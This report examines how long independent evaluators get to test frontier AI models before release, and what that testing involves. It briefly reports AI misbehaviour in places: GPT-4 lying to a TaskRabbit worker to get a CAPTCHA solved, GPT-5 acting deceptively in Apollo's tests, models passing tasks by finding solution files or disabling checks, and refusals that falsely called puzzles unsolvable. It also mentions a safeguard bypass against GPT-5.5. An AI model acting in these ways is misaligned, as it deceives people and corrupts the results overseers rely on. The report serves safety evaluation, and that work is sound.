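# How long independent evaluators get to test frontier AI models before release

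## What an evaluation window is and how its length is counted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before a company releases one, it tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills might make the model refuse to use them for the general public, and one that finds unwanted behaviour might disclose it or postpone the launch.

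An evaluation window is the period before a model's public release in which an independent organisation can test it. Several developers allow such testing, and reported windows range from a few days to several months. They are hard to compare, partly because developers never disclosed many of them and partly because the published figures measure different things.

### Who does the testing, and on whose terms

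A developer tests its own models under a safety policy it wrote. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, names levels of ability (such as "High" in biology) at which the company must add safeguards. The developer's staff can start testing while the model is still in training, know what went into it, and don't need anyone to grant them access. Outside evaluators have none of these advantages by default, but they bring specialist knowledge and their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that they protect the company against blind spots and against merely confirming what it already believes.

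Some outside reviews don't involve an evaluation window. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its own worst-case experiments over several weeks. The assessors commented on the methods and results but did not rerun the experiments, so those weeks don't count as testing time.

Five evaluators appear often in the public record. METR, a research nonprofit called ARC Evals until December 2023, measures how much a model can do without human help, especially in software and AI research. Apollo Research tests for deception and covert action. For GPT-5, it ran 26 evaluations across more than 180 test environments. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests knowledge of biology and practical tasks such as designing proteins. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology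 and also tries to break safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says the institute's experts found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the institute's US counterpart. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says both bodies have worked on capability assessments and on safeguards against biological misuse.

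Developers mostly give these organisations access voluntarily. In autumn 2026, NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluation and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. The developer therefore sets most of the terms. OpenAI has its assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, offers them payment that does not depend on the result, and reviews and approves what they publish. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, an unreleased model's outputs and the terms of the contract are both confidential.

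It is harder to tell how much this constrains evaluators in practice. METR (2026) attached a note on independence to its summary of testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released that summer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they were checking only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as formal oversight. SecureBio claims somewhat stronger protection for its independence, saying that developers may identify confidential business information for redaction but have no authority to conceal unfavourable findings.

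### What the evaluator gets to test

A week with a model can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what comes with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as one of three parts of access, next to access to the model and information about it. The shallowest access before release is what they call black-box: the evaluator sends the model requests and reads what comes back. With white-box access, the deepest kind, it can also inspect the model's internal states and retrain it. Outside evaluators often get black-box access only, with limited information about how the developer trained the model. (An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for weeks or months, can see a good deal more.)

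An evaluator with no window can still test publicly available models. METR's *Evaluation reports*, for example, labels its studies of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek "No company involvement". Charnock and colleagues see two problems with relying on public access. A commercial product's safeguards and usage limits can hide what the underlying model can do, and users already have access to any dangerous ability the evaluator finds.

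Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at various stages of training. The checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the version released to the public, especially if the window opens early. A longer window may therefore simply mean more time with a model that the developer later changes.

A helpful-only model is a version without trained refusals, which will answer even harmful requests. Evaluators ask for it because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The two versions can behave very differently. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the ordinary version acted deceptively in roughly 4% of test runs and the helpful-only version in 28%. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), outside evaluators at that time mainly tested models with their safeguards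 on, perhaps because they couldn't get any other version. That has since changed, at least at OpenAI. METR had a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which evaluators call "railfree", and so did SecureBio, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Even when evaluators have the right version, a model's first score is rarely its best. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by the UK institute in which raising the amount of text the model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved performance by up to 59%, with scores still rising at 100 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the model. To find out how a model got its score, evaluators read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and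 did in one test run.

Most of what the public learns about these evaluations comes from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and tests. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, which tend to be a better source on how long they had to test.

### Four measures of time

"The evaluator had two weeks" could mean any of the following:

- Notice: the time between the evaluator hearing of a coming release and the release itself. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days.
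- Days of access: the time during which the evaluator can actually use the model.
- Days of work: the time the evaluator spends on the evaluation, which may be shorter than the access or may run on after it ends.
- Days from first access to release: the gap between two dates on a calendar, whatever happened in between.

The length of METR's GPT-5 evaluation window depends on how it is counted. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives three dates from METR's timeline: a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, preliminary results on 1 August and the release on 7 August. There were 28 days between first access and release, and 22 between first access and preliminary results. The 22 days fit the "3 weeks" that OpenAI gives for METR's work in the system card. It's unclear how many days of access METR had, because it may or may not have been able to use the model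 after 1 August. The dates also don't show how much notice METR had, though it presumably knew by 10 July that a release was coming.

METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and did its work in three. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR's evaluation meets that norm if the window runs from 10 July to 6 August, the day before release, which is exactly 20 weekdays, but not if it runs from 10 July to 1 August, which is only 17.

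A length given in days is ambiguous unless the source specifies business or calendar days. For o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of April 2025, miclchen quotes a system card that gives the length of METR's work as 15 days and a METR report that gives it as three weeks. Fifteen business days make three calendar weeks, so these may well be the same period, but a reader who took "15 days" as calendar days would underestimate it by almost a week. SecureBio avoided this ambiguity by reporting its time with OpenAI's Astra model as "4 business days (6 calendar days)". None of these figures shows how many people were working, so "three weeks" could describe the work of two researchers or ten.

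There is also the question of when the clock should start. METR published a log of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, which METR describes as having taken two weeks in November 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR receives an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | METR gets a version with visible reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions |
| 7 November | METR receives another checkpoint |
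| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical questions |
| 11 November | METR learns that the 7 November checkpoint counts as final |
| 12 November | METR learns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report |

Ten days passed between the first checkpoint and the preliminary report. METR had the final checkpoint for seven of those days, and did not know about the possible bug for the first five. Apart from material on the early checkpoint, every result in the published report dates from after the bug notice. METR published on 19 November, so the main results come from at most a week of testing. "Two weeks" fairly describes the whole engagement but greatly overstates the testing time behind the main results.

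Measuring the window up to release is also slightly arbitrary. METR told OpenAI that if it had found serious risks in GPT-5, the best time to act on them would have passed before its access began, because some of those risks arise when a company uses a model internally or when someone steals it. For these risks, the evaluator's start date is what matters, and a four-week window just before launch can still be too late.

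### Gaps in the public record

Only disclosed durations can be compared, and disclosure is inconsistent. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency in the field "is quite poor overall right now". SecureBio has committed to stating its access window when it publishes a report. Other evaluators state theirs for only some models. For example, METR provided a day-by-day log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives no access dates, even though it lists the versions and documents METR received, including a setup guide.

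Miclchen's list is a convenient collection of the known figures, but Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for it. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected the result, and asks readers who need verified information to check the original sources. For the cases above, OpenAI's system card confirms the three weeks and the release date for GPT-5, and METR's log confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The dates of 10 July and 1 August come from the list's account of METR's timeline. Some other entries are inferences. The two and a half months for GPT-4o run from the start of a testing programme to the launch, and no source gives the time any one tester had. The list also leaves out every model for which nobody stated a duration, and miclchen warns that the remaining entries may not represent the industry's usual practice.

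It isn't clear which way the omissions bias the figures. Companies have some reason to disclose long windows and omit short ones, while evaluators have a reason to do the opposite, because a short window helps explain why their conclusions are tentative. The set of figures drawn from both companies' and evaluators' documents is small, so a few undisclosed windows, whether long or short, could noticeably change its average.

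## The human work that an independent evaluation takes

An evaluator with a week of access gets less than a week of testing. Someone has to agree a contract, connect the model to the test software, find the settings that bring out its abilities, run the tests, work out what the model did and write a report. Extra computing power greatly speeds up some of these jobs but doesn't help with others. How much an evaluator can do in a short access period depends largely on which jobs can be finished beforehand or left until afterwards.

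### The stages of an evaluation

An evaluation has roughly nine stages. The column on computing power gives a judgement from the nature of the work, not a measurement.

| Stage | Who does it | Does more computing power shorten it? | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and secure access | Lawyers and security staff on both sides | No | Nothing |
| Connecting the model to the test software | The evaluator's engineers, with the developer's help | Hardly | Access, though engineers can practise on an older model |
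| Elicitation | The evaluator's researchers | Partly: trials finish sooner, but people choose the next one | A working connection |
| Running the tasks | Software, with engineers watching for faults | Yes, down to the length of the slowest run | Settled prompts and settings |
| Reading transcripts | Researchers, helped by automated scanners | Partly | The first finished runs |
| Judging disputed runs | Researchers who know the task | No | The transcripts |
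| Grading by experts | Specialists such as virologists | No | The model's answers |
| Writing up | The evaluator's researchers | No | Results, though a draft can exist earlier |
| Review for confidential material | The developer's staff | No | A draft report |

Contracts and security take staff time at both the developer and the evaluator. Besides a non-disclosure agreement, secure access can involve temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which files and, for work on the developer's premises, personnel screening. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may have nobody with the experience or the time to set these up. The evaluator has to show that it can protect what it receives. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes this a condition of access.

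None of this work requires access to the new model, so an evaluator with a standing agreement can start testing on the first day, while a newcomer could spend a short testing window on paperwork. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison for each evaluation and follow common standards, which leave less to negotiate. One such standard is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary list of minimum conditions for independent evaluations.

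Evaluators can also do their planning early. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends preregistration. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. In preregistration, evaluators write down their experiments, have colleagues review them and approve a draft of the results report before they connect the model. The guide is mainly about tests that software can grade, but it suggests that many of the practices also apply to tests of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks.

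Evaluators have to connect the model to a harness, the software that hands it tasks, lets it use tools and records what it does. This takes care, because a model may do better in one harness than another. For that reason, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its own harness, Codex. METR had measured this effect when it switched its test software from Vivaria to Inspect. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models under both, using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 and 164. These differences lie within wide margins of error, but METR did find that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher under Vivaria. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on one of SecureBio's biology tests with or without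 the Codex harness, according to SecureBio. It is hard to know in advance whether the harness will affect a new model's score.

Problems with the connection, such as a misconfigured template or a compressed copy of the model, can also lower the model's scores without producing an error message. The International Network advises evaluators to compare their first results with those the developer or others have reported. An unreleased model may have no published scores, so the evaluator probably has to ask the developer for scores to compare.

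Elicitation comes next, and it is slow because each attempt depends on the last. A researcher runs a few tasks, reads the failures, changes the prompt or the settings and tries again. The International Network recommends dividing the test questions into three sets: two to five to explore by hand, about 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. Without this separation, evaluators can tune the prompts to the same questions they use for the reported score. Extra computing power lets them try several settings at once, but a person still has to understand why the model failed.

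Charnock and colleagues think a short testing window harms elicitation most. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom tools around the model or rerun failed tests. Evaluators can still find obvious weaknesses with their existing methods and tools.

### Running the tests and finding out what happened

Computing power helps most with running the tasks. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each model typically attempts each one eight times, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That makes around 1,840 runs per model, which computers can carry out in parallel. But the International Network recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones until the set-up works, since finding a fault after the full run means paying for that run twice.

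Each run produces a transcript. At five minutes each, reading METR's 1,840 transcripts would take one researcher about 153 hours, or nearly four weeks of full-time work. Five minutes is also very little time to review a task that would take a skilled person all day. In practice, evaluators read a sample and use software to search the rest.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of how far the software can replace reading. Its authors include staff of the UK institute, CAISI and METR. The team ran a set of 40 hacking puzzles ten times each, and the model did worse than they expected. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the model was declining to perform key steps, sometimes calling them too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few such cases but missed others, because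 models refuse in many different words. So the team had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and a researcher labelled a sample by hand to check it. The automated labels were right 99% of the time, but the check revealed a kind of refusal that the definitions had not covered, in which a model gave up and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable. The team rewrote the definition and repeated the automated sorting.

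A person therefore had to read transcripts twice, once to learn what to look for and once to check whether the scanner had found it. Skipping either reading could have left refusals unnoticed, and a refusal mistaken for inability makes a model seem less dangerous than it is.

Evaluators who put off reading the logs may discover after their access has ended that the harness didn't record everything they need, when they can no longer repeat the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls missing context the most common obstacle.

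Some transcripts lead to a dispute about the score. A model may pass a task by finding a solution file left in the test environment, or by disabling the check it was supposed to satisfy. Researchers then have to decide whether the run counts as a success, a failure or neither, and METR's time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that decision. More computing power doesn't help, because the decision needs someone who knows what the task was meant to measure. Reviewing the run can also reveal a fault in the task itself. When METR revised its suite of 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed 53 others, 40% of the suite in total, usually because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or opportunities to cheat. Checking that many tasks is hard to fit around the release of a new model.

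When an answer has no single correct form, specialists have to grade it or write a rubric that software can use to grade it. Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters for subjective judgements, because raters disagree, and prefer that they not see the automated grade first. The Frontier Model Forum says that few experts have both deep subject knowledge and skill in elicitation. Hiring more of them would shorten this stage, but each needs clearance to handle an unreleased model, so an evaluator can't easily recruit them once the testing window has opened.

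The write-up, the developer's review and the removal of material that could help someone cause harm can continue after the testing window closes, because they don't require access to the model. SecureBio sometimes consults academics, civil society groups and governments about such removals. But if the findings are to affect the launch, the developer needs at least a preliminary version, which nobody will have fully checked, before then.

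### The clerical work

Much of an evaluation is record-keeping. It requires little scientific judgement, but a mistake can make a good experiment useless.

The International Network wants evaluators to record each run's model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the amount of reasoning allowed and the scoring rules. It also wants them to label each run as debugging, tuning or final, because otherwise somebody may later average a broken trial into the published score. Software such as Inspect, which the UK institute developed, does much of this automatically, but people still have to decide what the labels mean and use them consistently.

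Evaluators also have to record which checkpoint produced each result. SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and, for simplicity, reported results only for the one that OpenAI described as representative of the launch version, plus a railfree copy of it. An evaluator that gets a new checkpoint halfway through can either repeat everything or publish results from both models and explain which is which. Rerunning the tests may take only hours of computing, but the evaluator then has to read the new transcripts, count the new refusals and settle the new disputes. The replacement can also have a fault of its own, as METR found with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

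Automated graders need supervision too. Dubois and colleagues have seen graders that started to do the task instead of marking it, refused to look at the material or reported things that weren't in the transcript. Their remedies include making the grader cite the relevant passage and comparing its marks with human ones. An evaluator that switches grading models has to repeat the comparison, even if the questions and rubric stay the same.

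Evaluators need to count refusals separately, since a refused question otherwise scores the same as a failed one. On some tests, SecureBio therefore reports one score that counts refusals as zero and another that leaves them out. It also separates refusals by the model from blocks by an external filter.

Redactions also create paperwork. SecureBio commits to saying whether anything it removed materially affects its conclusions, and to publishing corrections if it later finds errors. It must protect its own tests too, so somebody has to keep track of who has seen what. It keeps some tasks away from everyone outside the organisation, puts identifying strings in its tests so that it can detect leaks, and withholds the answers from developers. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't tell which tasks to train for.

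### SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5

SecureBio, a specialist team, assessed GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model of spring 2026. It had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, which is eight calendar days and six weekdays, one of them Good Friday. In that time it tested two checkpoints with OpenAI's external filter for biological content switched off, though the model itself could still refuse requests.

The automated part was large. SecureBio ran four knowledge tests on the later checkpoint, with at least ten passes through each. The Virology Capabilities Test alone, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, produced more than 3,000 answers. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken it. The model scored 56.2% on a test of molecular biology methods and 64.7% on one about dangerous human pathogens. On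 World-Class Bio, which has 96 open questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 53.2%, a little below some earlier OpenAI models once SecureBio had left out the questions those models refused.

It's not obvious how to rank these models by score, because models that refuse different questions have in effect taken different tests. On the pathogen test, an older model, Claude Opus 4, had scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but it had refused over 90% of the test's questions, while GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%.

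SecureBio also gave the model longer tasks that required tools. On three tasks about designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot, GPT-5.5 did well but set no records. On a nine-step protein design workflow, it refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions. Some refusals were partial. The model said it couldn't help, offered a safer alternative and then gave an answer that met many of the original criteria. In one of the nine tasks, every run contained a refusal and the model still earned marks. Software that only counted refusals or only looked at scores would have missed this combination, which matters to anyone deciding whether the safeguards work.

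Three scientists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology then questioned the model by hand. They spent about 22 hours in total on both checkpoints, or roughly one working day each if they shared the time equally. They found things that a fixed test probably wouldn't. One expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed much the same experiments as an unpublished study. In another conversation, it misread a paper and kept defending the error until the scientist pointed it out. Both findings depended on an expert who already knew the answer.

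SecureBio is fairly direct about what it couldn't establish:

- It did not systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The scientists noticed that a harmless framing could sometimes weaken a refusal, but they didn't pursue this.
- It could not determine the full extent of the model's virology knowledge, because the model refused too many questions in two of the experts' own fields.
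- It could not say how reliably the released product would refuse harmful requests, since the external filter was off during testing.

SecureBio was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards, and time was only one of the limits on its testing. A helpful-only version would have dealt with much of the second problem, but SecureBio does not describe either of the two checkpoints it received as helpful-only. Solving the third would have required the finished product with its filters on, which may not exist until shortly before launch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after a limited release to trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%.

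Jailbreak testing largely consists of skilled people trying different ways to get around a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says this manual testing takes substantial time and depends on the testers' creativity. SecureBio had three scientists and six weekdays, so it could hardly have done this thoroughly alongside its other work.

### Why human baselines are slow and expensive

A model's score is hard to interpret without a comparison such as a human baseline, which is how well skilled people do on the same task or how long they take. METR's time horizon depends entirely on these baselines, because METR can't interpret a model's success on a task without knowing how long the task takes a person.

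*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced METR's method, describes how the researchers measured the time people took to complete the tasks. Most of the times came from an existing collection of tasks called HCAST. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity worked in the same computing environment as the models and could earn bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The researchers recorded their screens and voices to check for cheating, including the use of forbidden AI tools. The study used 286 of about 460 attempts. The rest included failures, attempts with irregularities and attempts at tasks that weren't in the study. When nobody had succeeded at a task, the researchers estimated the time.

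This approach gets harder as models improve, because the useful tasks get longer. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than before, and used estimates for the other 26. One successful attempt at each of those 26 would take at least 208 hours of skilled work, not counting failed or abandoned attempts, and one attempt is a poor guide to how long a task normally takes.

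METR has to build longer tasks as models improve, because the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A stricter standard of success, such as the length of task a model completes 99% of the time, would require many more tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to get reliable human times for them.

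Expert results in biology are also incomplete. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions in a test. One expert whom GPT-5.5 did not beat on World-Class Bio had answered only two questions, both in their own field. SecureBio had expert results for only three of the nine protein design tasks.

An evaluator can collect human baselines at any time and reuse them for the next release, so this work need not use up any of a one-week testing window. But a week is far too short to collect missing baselines. If a new model can complete nearly every task with a known human time, the evaluator learns that its tests are too easy but has no way to replace them before launch.

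### A trial that no release window could hold

Knowledge tests also don't show whether a model would help a person do something dangerous. The most direct way to find out is to give the model to some people but not others and compare what each group manages to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory.

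The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Both groups worked on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials such as a virus engineered to make cells glow. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which reagents to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

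The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, though that gap could plausibly be chance. AI users also tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

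The trial shows that a model's high scores on biology questions may overstate how much it helps a novice in the lab. But so few people in either group finished the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the tasks proved much harder than their pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested.

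It also shows how much time and preparation this kind of evidence takes. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours in total. Before that, the researchers needed a laboratory equipped for work with infectious agents, safety training for everyone, and approval from an ethics board. Cells take days to grow, and more computers would not speed that up. The sessions alone lasted almost twice the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, and the paper appeared about six months after the last session.

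While the trial was running, the AI group gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. By the time Hong and colleagues published the results, developers had already superseded the models in the trial. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. A release decision can't wait for a study like this, so evaluators can only use an earlier one to interpret their quicker tests, and have to guess how much the new model would change the result.

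## 2022 to 2024: from months of testing for GPT-4 to days for o1

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In September 2024, METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview. These periods aren't directly comparable, and the evaluators who tested GPT-4 had more limited access than seven months might suggest.

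### GPT-4

More than 50 experts from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, law and education tested GPT-4, according to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI mainly wanted them for red-teaming, or open-ended attacks on a model to find its weaknesses. One red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a search tool for scientific papers, a chemical database, a supplier's catalogue and a program that plans chemical syntheses. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the model found similar compounds that were for sale. OpenAI warned that someone could use the same method to find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

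The experts worked with early versions of GPT-4 and later with versions that had unfinished safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to change the model and then tested again. It ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. So part of the seven months went into making the model safer, and the experts tested earlier versions than the one OpenAI released.

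ARC Evals, which later became METR, studied the narrower question of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help. Its researchers built a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, with a rented computer and a little money, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

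In the best-known example, the model asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

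ARC Evals concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But it could not fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks, and it never had the final version. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that the final version could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems, and that weaknesses in these areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment of the launched model would require ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, but released GPT-4 without either.

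In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. That figure fits the dates in the system card if it covers the whole programme. However, the card gives only the start of recruitment, not the date when any tester first used the model, and miclchen found no stated length of access for GPT-4. The card doesn't date the testers' discoveries either, so it's hard to know whether they found the most dangerous abilities in the first weeks or only after several months, and therefore how much a shorter programme would have missed.

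### Little outside evaluation after GPT-4

ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. Little is documented about the period after that. In May 2024, the blog AI Lab Watch published *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, which argued that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since Claude 2, although many people in AI safety believed otherwise. On its website, which the post quotes, METR described the earlier work as pilots of "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and said it had no formal arrangements for access.

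AI Lab Watch's criticism was about evaluations of dangerous abilities, and it did not dispute that companies used outside red-teamers. It estimated that a red-teamer typically spends about ten hours exploring a model, while a specialist evaluator brings a set of tests that took about 10,000 hours to develop. If GPT-4's 50 experts had each spent ten hours, they would have spent 500 hours in total, or about three months of full-time work for one person. The ten-hour figure is a general estimate and may be wrong for GPT-4, but it shows how a programme can last for months with little testing.

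Companies had some reasons for keeping evaluators out. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support from its staff. AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be difficult to provide, but didn't see why ordinary access through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, would be. It also acknowledged that early access makes leaks more likely. A commenter on its post reported that an employee of one AI company had called outside evaluators "very slow" and thought the company was far better at elicitation. This report is second-hand and anonymous, though developers plausibly know best how to get results from their own models. Neither point addresses AI Lab Watch's argument that an evaluator who can publish makes the company accountable to the public.

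### What governments were promised

In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others promised outside red-teaming for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. A company could arguably keep this promise by hiring individual experts for a few hours each, without letting a specialist evaluator run its own tests.

It was less clear what access companies had promised in the UK. At the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023, several countries and leading companies "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing" new models, according to a UK AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) document quoted in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. Politico and UK government press releases went further, reporting that companies had committed to giving the institute access before release. AI Lab Watch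 suspected that these reports were mistaken, because it found no specific commitments in the summit's session on safety testing. It was also puzzled that the companies hadn't clarified what they had agreed to.

By May 2024, AI Lab Watch could find only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside groups that apparently included the UK institute. The groups received only safety-trained versions and could not fine-tune them, and the safety filters stayed on for 1.0 Ultra. According to Google's technical report, as quoted by miclchen, the groups testing 1.5 Pro had black-box access for "a number of weeks". As with GPT-4, the evaluators seem to have had fairly long but limited access.

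### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Red-teaming ran from early March until late June, starting about ten weeks before the launch and ending about six weeks after it. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases, with 10 red-teamers in the first, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. More than 100 people took part. Testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and spoke to near-final versions through the iPhone app in the last.

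OpenAI initially launched GPT-4o with text output only, although the model can also produce speech. The testing in June came too late to affect that launch, but it could still influence the voice features before the public got them.

METR and Apollo Research also evaluated GPT-4o only after its text version had launched. METR gave it 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested whether the model could reason about itself and about what others believe, since a model would need both abilities to deceive its overseers. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at using this kind of reasoning in practical tasks. Apollo thought it unlikely that the model was capable of catastrophic scheming. If either evaluator had found a serious problem, OpenAI would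 have had to restrict a product that people were already using.

OpenAI's internal testing was also hurried. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported (in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal) that staff had squeezed the tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet its May launch date. The model was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the Post's three anonymous sources. The three said that safety team members had felt pressure to hurry, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

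OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the single week and said it had been enough to complete the tests. He gave some details in support:

- The team had started dry runs a few weeks earlier, so that it could begin as soon as the model was ready.
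- It had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- Company leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

The two sides agree on the length of the test but disagree about whether it was adequate. The preparation strengthens OpenAI's case because it let the team spend most of the week testing. The fallback plan is weaker support, since it could only help if the team noticed a problem within the week. OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have limited time to analyse them. The same member of the preparedness team said the timing was "not the best way to do it", and Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

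In the GPT-4o system card, dated 8 August, OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout development and again in a "final sweep" before launch, but it did not say how long the sweep took. Some of the published results must come from outside the launch week, because a study of the voice model's persuasiveness surveyed people again a week after they first heard it. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as borderline medium risk for persuasion and low risk in its three other categories.

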